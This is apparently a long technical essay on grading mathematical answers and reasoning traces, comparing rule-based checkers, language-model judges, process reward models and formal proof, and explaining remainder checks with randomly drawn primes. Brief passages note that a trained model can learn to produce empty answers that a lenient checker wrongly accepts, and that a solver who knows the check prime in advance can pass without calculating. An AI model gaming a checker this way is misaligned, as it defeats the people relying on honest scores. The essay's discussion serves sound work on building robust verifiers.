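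Xin's audit used 4,990 reference answers and 43 kinds of rewrite. The four configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites that should have passed. Each figure covers only the categories that the configuration is supposed to handle, so the totals range from about 23,000 to 31,000 rewrites, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. The fairest comparison is between the two Math-Verify configurations, which gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the same 31,266 pairs. Real models don't write full stops and stray line breaks as often as Xin's program did, so these results don't show how much a benchmark score would change.

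Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used 8,000 real responses from four models. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response as matching the reference or not. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. Three rule-based checkers then marked the strongest model's responses. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was at least 0.99 throughout. Recall, the share of right answers that a checker accepts, ranged from 0.95 on the easiest dataset to 0.78 for the weakest checker on the hardest. On general science questions, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. Recall also fell as the responding models got stronger.

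A checker's precision depends on how often the model is right. If 80% of responses are right, a checker with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.99 accepts 76 right answers and about 0.77 wrong ones in every 100 responses, which means it accepts 3.8% of the 20 wrong answers. If 95% of responses are right, the same recall and precision mean that it accepts 18% of the wrong answers.

On the same responses, a language model working alone was not much better than the rules. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, accepted 88% to 95% of the right answers, and one smaller model accepted only 72% to 78%. Applying the rules first and using a model only to recheck the answers they rejected worked better. With Qwen2.5-7B as the model, this method accepted 90% to 98% of the right answers, and at least 97% of the answers it accepted were right.

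The results change when answers are hard to compare. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) chose 250 problems with such answers and collected 750 responses from three models. The table restates their results in terms of the two kinds of mistake. AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model, which gives each response a score, and the user sets the threshold for acceptance.

| Checker | Type | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
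|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward, from the verl training library | Rules | 89.9% | 0.3% |
| math_verify, from verl | Rules | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify, called directly | Rules | 61.4% | 1.6% |
| general-verifier | Language model | 50.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | Reward model | 8.3% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | Reward model | 37.6% | 18.1% |

Raising the threshold makes the model accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. Both error rates also depend heavily on the test material. Gupta and Joshi cite another study that created its wrong answers by artificially corrupting right ones. In that study, the same AceMath model accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the right ones.

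Language models sometimes accept answers with no content, a mistake that rule-based checkers mostly avoid. Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with worthless answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted an empty symbol, such as a lone bracket, 44.4% of the time. Larger models did better on average, but not reliably. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4% of these symbols, while the math version of the same size accepted 18.9%. A small checker called xVerify-3B, trained to give a verdict without any reasoning, accepted 0.2%. All of these models are old, and a current one may do better. These errors matter most in training, where a model can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts.

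Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers when the answers are complicated enough. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) compared Math-Verify with OpenAI's o3 on answers such as matrices and equations. They took 100 cases where only Math-Verify marked the answers equivalent and 100 where only o3 did, and kept the 168 on which two human annotators agreed. The annotators agreed with o3 in 158 of these (94.05%). They judged 93 of the 168 pairs not equivalent, and since o3 was wrong in only 10 cases overall, Math-Verify must have accepted a wrong answer in at least 83. The 94.05% doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy, because the sample excludes every case where the two checkers agreed, whether they were right or wrong.

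### Shares of all answers

A similar confusion affects error rates from Cai and colleagues, who examined 500 responses to MATH problems from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 responses (10.4%) and wrongly accepted none. A language model acting as judge wrongly rejected 81 (16.2%) and wrongly accepted 168 (33.6%). Cai and colleagues call these percentages "marginal rates", meaning shares of all 500 responses. Gupta and Joshi repeat them as "false positives" and "false negatives" without that label, although they define false positives as a share of wrong answers and false negatives as a share of right answers.

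The error rates must be higher as a share of only the right or only the wrong answers. At least 168 of the 500 responses were wrong, so at most 332 were right, and the rule-based checker rejected at least 52/332, or 15.7%, of the right answers. At least 81 were right, so at most 419 were wrong, and the judge accepted at least 168/419, or 40.1%, of the wrong ones. Cai and colleagues don't say how many of the 500 were right. If half were, the rule-based checker rejected 20.8% of the right answers and the judge accepted 67.2% of the wrong ones.

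Shares of all answers are still useful because they show directly how far off a score is. The rule-based checker's score was 10.4 points too low and the judge's was 17.4 points too high (33.6 − 16.2), so their scores for the same 500 responses would have been 27.8 points apart.

### Correcting a score

Let a be the model's true accuracy, r the false-rejection rate (the share of right answers that the checker rejects) and f the false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). The checker passes a share 1 − r of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

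observed accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f.

For a = 80%, r = 10% and f = 2%, this gives 0.80·0.90 + 0.20·0.02 = 0.720 + 0.004 = 0.724. The model appears to score 72.4%. If the observed score is s, solving for a gives

a = (s − f)/(1 − r − f),

and here (0.724 − 0.020)/0.880 = 0.80, as it should be. Cai and colleagues use the same relation to correct rewards during training.

In this example the checker rejects 27.6 of every 100 responses, and 8 of those were right. So 29% of its rejections are mistakes, although it rejects only 10% of right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. Like the 29%, that figure is a share of rejections and not r, though both Xin and Cai et al. call a figure of about 38% a false-negative rate.

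The correction is accurate only if r and f are. If r is really 10% but is assumed to be 5%, the formula turns the 72.4% into 75.7%. The formula also assumes that r and f are the same for every model and problem, and Huang and colleagues found that they are not. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 75%, and the checker accepts no wrong answers. If it rejects 12% of the stronger model's right answers, because that model writes them in more varied ways, and 3% of the weaker model's, the observed scores are 70.4% for the stronger model and 72.8% for the weaker one, which reverses their order.

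For modular problems, repairing the checker is much better than correcting the score, because with a single integer to compare, r and f can both be zero on responses that follow the stated format. The formula is mainly useful for interpreting results that someone else has produced with a checker whose error rates are known.

### Testing the checker

Xin's method works well on a small scale. The tester rewrites a reference answer in ways that keep its meaning and confirms that the checker accepts every version, then changes the answer slightly and confirms that the checker rejects every altered version. No one has to judge the versions by hand, because the way each one is made determines the right verdict. The table applies this method to 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7, assuming that the question asked for a whole number from 0 to 6 in a box.

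| Response | Verdict | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in a box | Pass | The basic case |
| 4 in a box, with spaces and a line break inside | Pass | Whitespace |
| "4." in a box | Pass | Punctuation |
| "x ≡ 4 (mod 7)" in a box | Pass | Reading the residue, not the modulus |
| 3 in a box, then a correction and 4 in a new box | Pass | Taking the last box |
| 5 in a box | Fail | Off by one |
| 14 in a box | Fail | Searching for the character 4 |
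| −3 in a box | Fail, log as congruent | Range |
| 11 in a box | Fail, log as congruent | Range |
| "x ≡ 4 (mod 8)" in a box | Fail | Wrong modulus |
| "4 or 5" in a box | Fail, log as two answers | Hedging |
| An empty box | Fail, log as no answer | Missing content |

The answer "x ≡ 4 (mod 7)" breaks the stated format, so the examiner has to choose whether to accept it, and should do so before seeing any results because a later decision can favour one model.

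A program can apply every row to every problem in the set, but repeating the table over thousands of small remainders adds little, because a rule-based checker treats 4 and 5 the same way. New kinds of rewrite and references of very different sizes add more. Xin's off-by-one fault would appear only in a row with a reference of 10,000 or more, such as 123,456 modulo 1,000,003 with 123,457 as the near miss. The set should also include a problem with a negative intermediate value, such as (2 − 5) mod 7, to expose a reference computed by C's rule.

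Rewrites only cover mistakes that somebody thought of, so after the first real run the examiner should read a sample of the rejected responses, starting with those the program could not parse, and a smaller sample of the accepted ones. If two checkers are available, the examiner can find faults faster by reading the cases where they disagree, but those cases can't give an overall error rate. The examiner should add each wrongly marked response to the table, so that a later change to the checker can't bring the same fault back unnoticed.

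## Checking the written steps

Reducing the exponent in 3⁴⁶ mod 7 by the cycle length, 6, gives the correct answer, 4. Wrongly reducing it by the modulus, 7, also gives 4, so an answer check passes both methods. Only the trace can show the difference, and every statement in the faulty trace may still be true.

### The procedure

The grader first splits the trace into claims, which are statements that are each true or false on their own. Line breaks don't reliably separate claims, because a line such as "46 = 6·7 + 4, so 3⁴⁶ ≡ 3⁴" contains two claims and an inference. For *ProcessBench*, a test of how well graders find errors in mathematical solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to divide the solutions again into steps of similar size. The model also altered the text in under 0.5% of cases, and they discarded the solutions whose final answers had changed. A stricter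 safeguard is to remove all spaces and line breaks from both versions and reject any pair that doesn't match.

Each claim then gets a label, which determines the test.

| Label | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 81 = 7·11 + 4 | Recompute both sides |
| Congruence | 3⁴ ≡ 4 (mod 7) | Check that 7 divides the difference |
| Use of a theorem | 3⁶ ≡ 1 (mod 7), because 7 is prime | Check the theorem's conditions: 7 is prime and does not divide 3 |
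| Inference | So 3⁴⁶ ≡ 3⁴ (mod 7) | Find the claims it relies on and check that they are enough |

Some claims need two labels and have to pass both tests, such as the last example, which is both a congruence and an inference. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. Recomputing a line checks only whether the conclusion is true.

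Recomputing each claim takes a line or two of Python. The program should accept = in place of ≡, as in "81 = 4 (mod 7)", since the meaning is clear.

For each inference, the grader names the earlier claims it relies on and the rule that leads from them to the new claim. Modular arithmetic uses few rules, so the grader can write out their conditions in advance. Cancelling a number requires that it have no common factor with the modulus, and Euler's theorem requires the same of the base. Reducing an exponent to r by subtracting multiples of m requires bʳ⁺ᵐ ≡ bʳ, where b is the base, because adding m to the exponent repeatedly then never changes the remainder. If b and the modulus have no common factor, this is the same as requiring bᵐ ≡ 1, but the longer form also works when they do have one. For example, 2⁸ and 2⁴ both end in 6, so a model can reduce 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁴ modulo 10, but it can't reduce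 it to 2⁰ because 2⁴ and 2⁰ have different remainders.

The grader also marks attempts that the model abandoned or corrected. For example, the line "3⁵ = 243 = 7·34 + 6, no, 7·34 is 238, so the remainder is 5" contains a false claim that no later step uses, so the claim belongs on a separate list of corrected errors.

### Two traces for 3⁴⁶ mod 7

The table grades two invented traces. The first uses the cycle length and the second reduces the exponent by the modulus.

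| Line | Claim | Relies on | Recomputed | Follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3⁶ = 729 = 7·104 + 1 | – | True | – |
| 1.2 | 3⁶ ≡ 1 (mod 7) | 1.1 | True | Yes |
| 1.3 | 46 = 6·7 + 4 | – | True | – |
| 1.4 | 3⁴⁶ ≡ 3⁴ (mod 7) | 1.2, 1.3 | True | Yes |
| 1.5 | 3⁴ = 81 = 7·11 + 4 | – | True | – |
| 1.6 | 3⁴⁶ ≡ 4 (mod 7) | 1.4, 1.5 | True | Yes |
| 2.1 | 46 = 7·6 + 4 | – | True | – |
| 2.2 | 46 ≡ 4 (mod 7) | 2.1 | True | Yes |
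| 2.3 | 3⁴⁶ ≡ 3⁴ (mod 7) | 2.2 | True | No |
| 2.4 | 3⁴ = 81 = 7·11 + 4 | – | True | – |
| 2.5 | 3⁴⁶ ≡ 4 (mod 7) | 2.3, 2.4 | True | Yes, but from a faulty line |

All eleven claims are true, so a program that recomputes every line passes both traces. Lines 1.4 and 2.3 state the same claim, and the fault is in the reason given for it, so testing that claim alone cannot distinguish the traces.

Line 2.3 relies on 46 ≡ 4 (mod 7) and on the rule that one can reduce an exponent by 7. That rule requires 3¹¹ ≡ 3⁴ (mod 7), which is false because 3¹¹ leaves a remainder of 5 and 3⁴ leaves 4. In the first trace, the condition is 3¹⁰ ≡ 3⁴ (mod 7), which holds because both leave 4.

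If a trace states 3⁴⁶ ≡ 3⁴ without a reason, there is no rule to test, so the fair mark is "unsupported", not "wrong". The examiner can then set the same problem with exponent 65, where the false rule gives a wrong answer.

### The graders and what they cost

A program can redo the calculations and, if it can parse the trace well enough, test the conditions. Other graders use language models, such as a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution, or a general model prompted to find the first error. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write statements together with their proofs, and a small program checks that each proof is complete.

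| Grader | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that recomputes claims | Every false calculation or congruence that it can read | True claims reached by a false rule | Almost nothing to run, but someone must write the reader |
| Links from steps to premises | Unsupported steps, and later steps that inherit an error | Errors in judging the links | About three model calls per step |
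| Process reward model | Errors like those in its training data | Many first errors, even in easy problems | Cheap to run, but needs many labelled steps for training |
| General model as judge | Errors of any kind, including bad logic | Single false lines in a long trace | Can be several times the length of the solution |
| Lean | Any false statement given to it | Faults that disappear in translation | Translating every step |

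### Recomputing in words and in code

A program can recompute a step only if it can parse it, and models word their steps in many ways. One remedy is to have a language model write the checking code. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) compared this with checking in words, on ordinary rather than modular arithmetic. Each equation joined 3 to 10 random three-digit numbers with plus and minus signs. For each length, 500 equations had the right result and 500 had a result that was wrong by at most 5%. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, judged the equations by reasoning step by step in words, and then by writing a short Python script to compare the two sides.

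When the models reasoned in words, the small model's accuracy fell sharply as the sums got longer, while a 3B model's stayed stable. Having the small model write code instead removed most of the decline. Kang and colleagues argue that a small model can't store all the arithmetic facts it needs. They support this with a proof that, without a tool, a checker for a + b = c has to store an amount of information that grows with the cube of the range of the numbers. The proof treats addition as a table to memorize, so it has little bearing on a model that has learned how to add, but the experiment doesn't depend on the proof.

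Checking with code also took fewer tokens than checking in words. On MATH problems, the 1B model's average solution was 574 tokens long. Checking it in words took 4,431 tokens, and writing the checking code took 611. When the code was used to filter solutions before another checker, it helped most in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability, but it made results worse in geometry and on the hardest problems. A filter also can't recover a correct solution that it has wrongly rejected.

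Code doesn't check the reasoning unless someone asks for that. A model asked to check the second trace for 3⁴⁶ might well write `pow(3, 46, 7) == 4`, which is true but doesn't test the exponent rule.

Much larger models also miss errors when they check many sums at once. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of Verification*, started from a row of four-digit numbers, added each neighbouring pair to make a shorter row, and repeated this until one number was left. They made 500 calculations of each size and changed one digit in about half of them. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of the share of correct calculations that the grader passes and the share of faulty ones in which it names the first false step. A grader that passes everything scores 0. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024.

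| Starting numbers | Additions to check | Whole trace at once | One addition at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 93.3 | 97.9 |
| 6 | 15 | 46.3 | 98.1 |
| 8 | 28 | 49.5 | 98.1 |

When checking the whole trace, the model was prompted to examine each equation, and its written check looked as if it had done so. Checking one addition at a time was not enough for the 7B version of the same model, which reached only 70.7 on 28 additions. A program can grade lines this simple better than a model can.

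### Links from steps to premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, automated the linking. For each step, a model lists only the earlier steps needed to support it. The model then checks the step's mathematics in isolation and, in a separate call, checks its logic against the listed premises alone. Finally, a program follows the links and marks every sound step that depends on a faulty one. Mukherjee and colleagues call these "accumulation errors", and they call errors in the step itself "native errors". In the second trace for 3⁴⁶, line 2.3 is a native error and line 2.5 is an accumulation error.

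Large models found most of the premises, with Llama 3.1 70B identifying over 96% on all four problem sets. Extra premises do little harm, but a step can't be verified if a premise it needs is missing. The next table shows how often two models correctly labeled the steps in wrong solutions to grade-school word problems.

| Model | Shown to the model | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
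|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Only the premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Only the premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The largest gain is on accumulation errors, which matter least when the goal is only to find where a trace first goes wrong. Detection of native errors improved by 7 to 14 points. Checking steps against only their premises also leads to more false rejections, especially by small models. On solutions to MATH problems that reached the right answer, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 90.6% of steps correctly with the full context and 51.0% with only the premises. GPT-4o dropped from 98.6% to 91.8%. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview, and when two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with 5 of its error labels.

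They also compared real mistakes with mistakes that GPT-4o had inserted into correct solutions. On the same word problems, with the full context, GPT-4o's accuracy was 53.8% for the real mistakes and 75.3% for the inserted ones. Testing a grader only on inserted mistakes would therefore overestimate its accuracy on real ones.

Fang and colleagues argue that picking out a minimal set of premises is too fragile for free prose. They checked solutions one paragraph at a time, showing the grader everything before it. With Qwen2.5-72B on the MATH part of ProcessBench, this scored 75.2, against 66.5 for premise links and 60.7 for checking the whole solution at once. They took the premise-link figures from a public rebuttal by Mukherjee's team rather than running that method themselves. In their own addition test, where each sum has exactly two inputs, they gave the grader only those inputs. Modular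 traces are closer to the addition test than to free prose. An examiner can make linking easier by asking the model to number its lines and cite the ones it uses, though this may change the trace it writes.

### ProcessBench

ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues, contains 3,400 solutions from twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad mathematics. The grader has to identify the first wrong step in each solution or say that there is none. Wrong steps include incorrect calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications. The paper doesn't report modular problems separately.

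People with doctoral-level mathematics labeled the solutions in ProcessBench. Three of them marked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. About 30% of the solutions were discarded, nearly all because no three annotators agreed. On faulty solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the first three annotators agreed only 47.8% of the time. Since the solutions that people found hardest to grade are missing, scores on ProcessBench probably overstate the graders' accuracy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these removals could bias the collection, but add that some of the missing solutions may have been too hard for the annotators as well.

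The table gives F1 scores, calculated as above. GSM8K is the grade-school set, and the average covers all four sets.

| Grader | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | General model | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| GPRM-14B | Process reward model | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | Process reward model | 73.7 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | General model | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
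| GPT-4o | General model | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Process reward model | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

In the comparison by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, the best score is 87.9, from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Their own GPRM-14B is the best of the process reward models. The comparison includes no general model released after 2024, and the best current models would probably score higher. According to *OPV* (2025), most models that reason at length score above 90 at detecting that a ProcessBench solution contains an error somewhere, although most of the open ones still struggle to locate it. *OPV* also argues that the mistakes in ProcessBench are fairly elementary, because the models that wrote the solutions did not reason at length first.

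Modular arithmetic is closer to the grade-school problems in GSM8K than to the Olympiad sets, and GPRM-14B scored lower on GSM8K than QwQ-32B-Preview and GPT-4o did. GPRM-14B accepted 93.4% of the error-free GSM8K solutions but found the first error in only 62.3% of the faulty ones.

Some of the weakness of process reward models comes from their training labels. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, the dataset used to train the sixth grading model in the table. Math-Shepherd's labels instead estimate how often a solution that continues from a given step reaches the right answer. Line 2.3 of the second trace would get a top mark, because any competent continuation from 3⁴⁶ ≡ 3⁴ ends in 4. Zheng and colleagues object more generally that solutions with right answers but invalid steps distort these estimates. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also concludes that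 labels for individual steps remain particularly important for ProcessBench. Process reward models matter mainly because developers use them to choose among solutions and to train other models.

Even a grader that detects an error may point to the wrong line, because an error can show several steps after it began. For example, a trace might include an early false claim that the powers of 3 repeat every 8 steps, and look sensible until a later line contradicts it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes a method that looks separately for the line where the error shows and the line where it started. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the method raised the share of first errors found by 0 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with judging the whole solution at once.

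How the question is worded also affects how well a judge finds errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests judges on much harder, open-ended mathematics, found GPT-5 the strongest overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close at labelling each step right or wrong but was weaker at identifying the first error. Strong models were better at finding the first error when they labelled every step, with the first step labelled wrong taken as their answer, than when asked for it directly. Weaker models could do worse with this method. It therefore makes sense to ask a strong judge for a verdict on every line.

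### Formal proof

Lean can prove in one line that 3⁴⁶ leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7, but this checks only the answer, which Python can do just as well. To check the model's written steps, someone has to translate each one into Lean, and the translation can remove an error that was in the original.

Suppose the translator writes line 2.3 as "if 46 ≡ 4 (mod 7), then 3⁴⁶ ≡ 3⁴ (mod 7)". Lean will accept a proof of this, because in formal logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its second half is true. The translator has to state the general rule behind the line instead, which is "for all a and b, if a ≡ b (mod 7), then 3ᵃ ≡ 3ᵇ (mod 7)". This rule has no proof because it fails for a = 7 and b = 0, where 3⁷ leaves remainder 3 and 3⁰ leaves remainder 1. A language model that keeps rewriting its translation until Lean accepts it could easily end up with the first version.

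Mukherjee and colleagues point out that translating ordinary language into Lean is difficult and that the approach often assumes the solution is already known. A strict formal check can also reject many reasoning traces, as Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) show in *VeriCoT*, which uses a different tool and tests reasoning outside mathematics. A language model translates each step into logic, and an automatic solver called Z3 tests whether it follows from the steps before it. If it doesn't, the model proposes the missing premises from the source text or common sense, and the solver tries again. The system passed 45.2% of traces on logic puzzles, 25.3% on biomedical questions and 15.2% on tax law questions. Among the traces that passed, the answers were right 94.1%, 84.3% and 87.0% of the time, respectively.

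The method also rejected many right answers. On the logic puzzles, the model answered 75.8% correctly, and 42.5% of all traces were both correct and passed, so a little over half of the right answers got through. On the tax questions, the corresponding figures were 80.0% and 13.2%, so about one right answer in six got through. Some of the rejected traces may have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The method helps readers by listing the premises a trace needs. If the second trace passed such a system at all, the list should include "exponents can be reduced by the modulus", which a reader could then reject.

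### Harmless slips and unusual routes

One objection to grading steps is that it penalizes good work, since models make false starts, fix small mistakes as they go and sometimes use a method the examiner never thought of.

Unusual routes are a problem only for a grader that compares traces with a reference solution. For example, a trace might use 3⁴⁶ = 27¹⁵·3 and 27 ≡ −1 (mod 7) to get 3⁴⁶ ≡ (−1)¹⁵·3 = −3 ≡ 4 (mod 7). A grader looking for 3⁶ ≡ 1 would reject this trace because it doesn't mention the cycle of remainders. The procedure above accepts it because every claim is true and follows from the ones before.

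Slips are harder to judge because researchers treat them differently. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels the trace up to each step, and after the first error it labels every longer version wrong too, because later steps inherit the error and it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct. This works when the rest of the trace builds on the mistake, but a trace in which the model writes a wrong remainder and fixes it in the next line would also be labeled wrong.

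Zhang and colleagues found that a grader shown only the steps so far identified the true first error in 49.2% of their cases and flagged a different step in 37.6%. When the grader also saw the later steps, it flagged a different step in 15.7% of cases. They attributed the drop largely to detours that the grader had mistaken for errors. It is therefore better to grade a trace after the model has finished it, unless the purpose is to stop the model midway.

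The links allow a fairer rule for slips. The grader starts at the final answer and follows the links back through every claim the answer relies on. The trace fails if any claim on that path is false or unsupported. A false or unsupported claim off the path, such as the corrected remainder of 3⁵ above, goes on the separate list. If the model announces a correction but a later line still uses the old value, the error is on the path and counts.

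The examiner also has to decide how much a trace may leave out. ProcessBench counts a missing necessary justification as an error. A workable rule for modular arithmetic is that a line needs no further support if it follows from earlier lines by one calculation or one rule on the examiner's list. Under this rule, a model may go straight from 3⁴⁶ ≡ 3⁴ to 3⁴⁶ ≡ 4, but not from the question to the answer. The examiner should fix the rule before grading and also report the strict count, in which any error fails a trace. Of the 154 physics traces with right answers that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, 130 pass under the strict count, and 152 pass if only errors that undermine the argument fail a trace.

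## Using remainders to check large calculations

A grader can check calculations with large numbers by comparing remainders instead of the full numbers, which takes less arithmetic than recomputing every line of the trace.

Suppose a model writes 347 × 286 = 99,242. When divided by 9, 347 leaves a remainder of 5 and 286 leaves 7. The product must therefore leave the same remainder as 5 × 7 = 35, which is 8, and 99,242 does leave 8. This check is called casting out nines, and its earliest surviving description is in a work by the Indian astronomer Aryabhata II from about 950. It needs no long division because every power of 10 leaves 1 when divided by 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The digits of 99,242 add up to 26, and 2 + 6 = 8.

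If the model swaps two digits and writes 92,942 instead of 99,242, the digits still add up to 26, so the wrong result passes the check modulo 9. A check misses an error exactly when the modulus divides the error. Here the error is 99,242 − 92,942 = 6,300, which is divisible by both 9 and 7, so a check modulo 7 would miss it too. A check modulo 11 would catch it.

| Modulus | 347 leaves | 286 leaves | Product should leave | 99,242 leaves | 92,942 leaves |
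|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Casting out nines misses about one random error in nine, but slips in long multiplication are not random. It misses every reordering of the digits, every extra or missing zero at the end, and every partial product written one column out of place, because all of these change the result by a multiple of 9. A check modulo 11 catches any single wrong digit and any swap of neighbouring digits. It is not safe either. Swapping the first and third digits of 99,242 gives 29,942, which is off by 69,300 and passes all three checks in the table. (A rough estimate, 350 × 300 = 105,000, exposes it at once.)

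These checks apply only to exact equations between whole numbers. In a trace for a problem modulo 7, they can test the line 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907, but not 3¹⁵ ≡ 6 (mod 7), which is true even though its two sides leave different remainders when divided by 9.

### What a match proves

If the remainders differ, the calculation contains an error, but if they match, the result could still be off by a multiple of the modulus.

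Abd al-Qahir al-Baghdadi, a mathematician who died around 1037, missed this distinction in his treatise on arithmetic. *Extraction de la racine carrée d'un entier naturel chez al-Baghdādī* (Hachaïchi, Hamouda and Toumi, 2019) translates and analyses his chapter on square roots, which includes a check modulo 9. To check that 61 is the square root of 3,721, he notes that 61 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 9, that 7² = 49 leaves 4, and that 3,721 also leaves 4. When a number has no whole root, he includes the amount left over after subtracting the square. For example, 249 = 15² + 24, where 249 leaves 6, 15² leaves 0 and 24 leaves 6.

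Both calculations are correct. But al-Baghdadi then states that the work is right if the remainders agree and wrong if they don't, and only the second claim is true. Hachaïchi and colleagues say he mistook a one-way implication for an equivalence. His check on 3,721 would also accept the wrong roots 65, whose square is 4,225, and 16, which is 61 with its digits swapped. It accepts any root that leaves a remainder of 2 or 7 when divided by 9, so it misses about two in nine random wrong roots.

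### Drawing the modulus at random

A check with a fixed modulus misses the same errors every time. An examiner can avoid this by drawing the modulus at random from a long list of primes, because an error of limited size is divisible by only a few of them.

Take the product of two ten-digit numbers, which is less than 10²⁰. If the checker rejects any answer that is negative or at least 10²⁰, the error is also less than 10²⁰. Suppose that seven different primes above 1,000 divided the error. Then their product would divide it too, but that product is greater than 1,000⁷ = 10²¹. So at most six such primes divide the error. There are 135 primes between 1,000 and 2,000, and therefore

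probability that one random prime misses the error ≤ 6/135 ≈ 4.4%,

probability that three independent draws all miss it ≤ (6/135)³ ≈ 0.009%.

If the examiner makes sure that the three primes are different, the bound drops to about 0.005%.

The bound covers every possible wrong answer, including one designed to pass the check. The check is much more likely to catch an ordinary mistake than the bound guarantees. A prime p divides about one number in p, so a single randomly drawn prime misses an error with no special structure about once in 1,400 times. The error of 6,300 above has no prime factor larger than 7, so every prime on the list catches it.

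Longer answers need larger primes. An error in a 200-digit answer has at most 66 prime factors above 1,000, so a prime drawn at random from the 135 between 1,000 and 2,000 could miss the error with probability up to 49%. Between one and two million there are 70,435 primes, and at most 33 of them can divide an error of that size, so a prime drawn at random from this range misses the error with probability at most 0.05%.

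The examiner must draw the prime after the model has answered. A model given the prime 1,009 in advance could pass the check without multiplying 347 by 286. The correct product, 99,242, leaves a remainder of 360 when divided by 1,009, so the wrong answers 360 and 100,251 (99,242 + 1,009) would also pass. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) uses the same order in its method for proving that a transformer's calculations were done correctly. The verifier draws a fresh random value after each message from the prover, the party trying to show that the calculations are correct.

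An examiner who wants a test that other people can repeat exactly can compute the prime from the text of the problem and the answer with a hash function, which turns any text into a number that is hard to predict. Similarly, *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* requires each random value to depend on everything written before it when its protocol runs without a live exchange. A hashed prime is a weaker check than one drawn live if the solver can run the hash function itself, because it can then try wrong answers until one passes. Using more primes makes that search longer.

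Checking remainders saves no work for two ten-digit numbers, since Python can redo the multiplication exactly. Random checks are useful when the calculation is large and the checker has little computing power. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, gives the example of a business that sends its data processing to a cloud provider and wants a guarantee that the result is correct without repeating the work. He also mentions an earlier method by Freivalds for checking the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers.

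Suppose that A, B and C are n × n matrices of residues modulo a prime p, and someone claims that C = AB. The checker draws a vector r of n random residues and compares A(Br) with Cr. For n = 1,000, this takes 3 million multiplications, while computing AB by the schoolbook method takes a billion. If an entry of C is wrong, then for any choice of the other numbers in r, at most one value of the number that multiplies the wrong entry can make the two results match, so the chance of missing the error is at most 1/p.

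### Answers that carry their own proof

For some problems, a solver can supply a few extra numbers, called a certificate, that prove the answer is correct. The check then doesn't depend on chance, and the checker doesn't need to know the answer beforehand.

A modular inverse can be checked with one multiplication, however it was found. The inverse of 7 modulo 26 is the number whose product with 7 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 26. A solver might find it by trying all the residues or by using Euclid's algorithm, a method of repeated division. The answer 15 is correct because 7·15 = 105 = 4·26 + 1. If a model answers that 6 has no inverse modulo 26, it can prove this by showing that 2 divides both numbers. Every multiple of 6 then leaves an even remainder, so none leaves 1.

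The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers takes slightly more. To prove that the GCD of 252 and 198 is 18, the solver supplies the numbers 4 and −5, and the checker confirms three facts:

- 252·4 − 198·5 = 1,008 − 990 = 18
- 252 = 18·14
- 198 = 18·11

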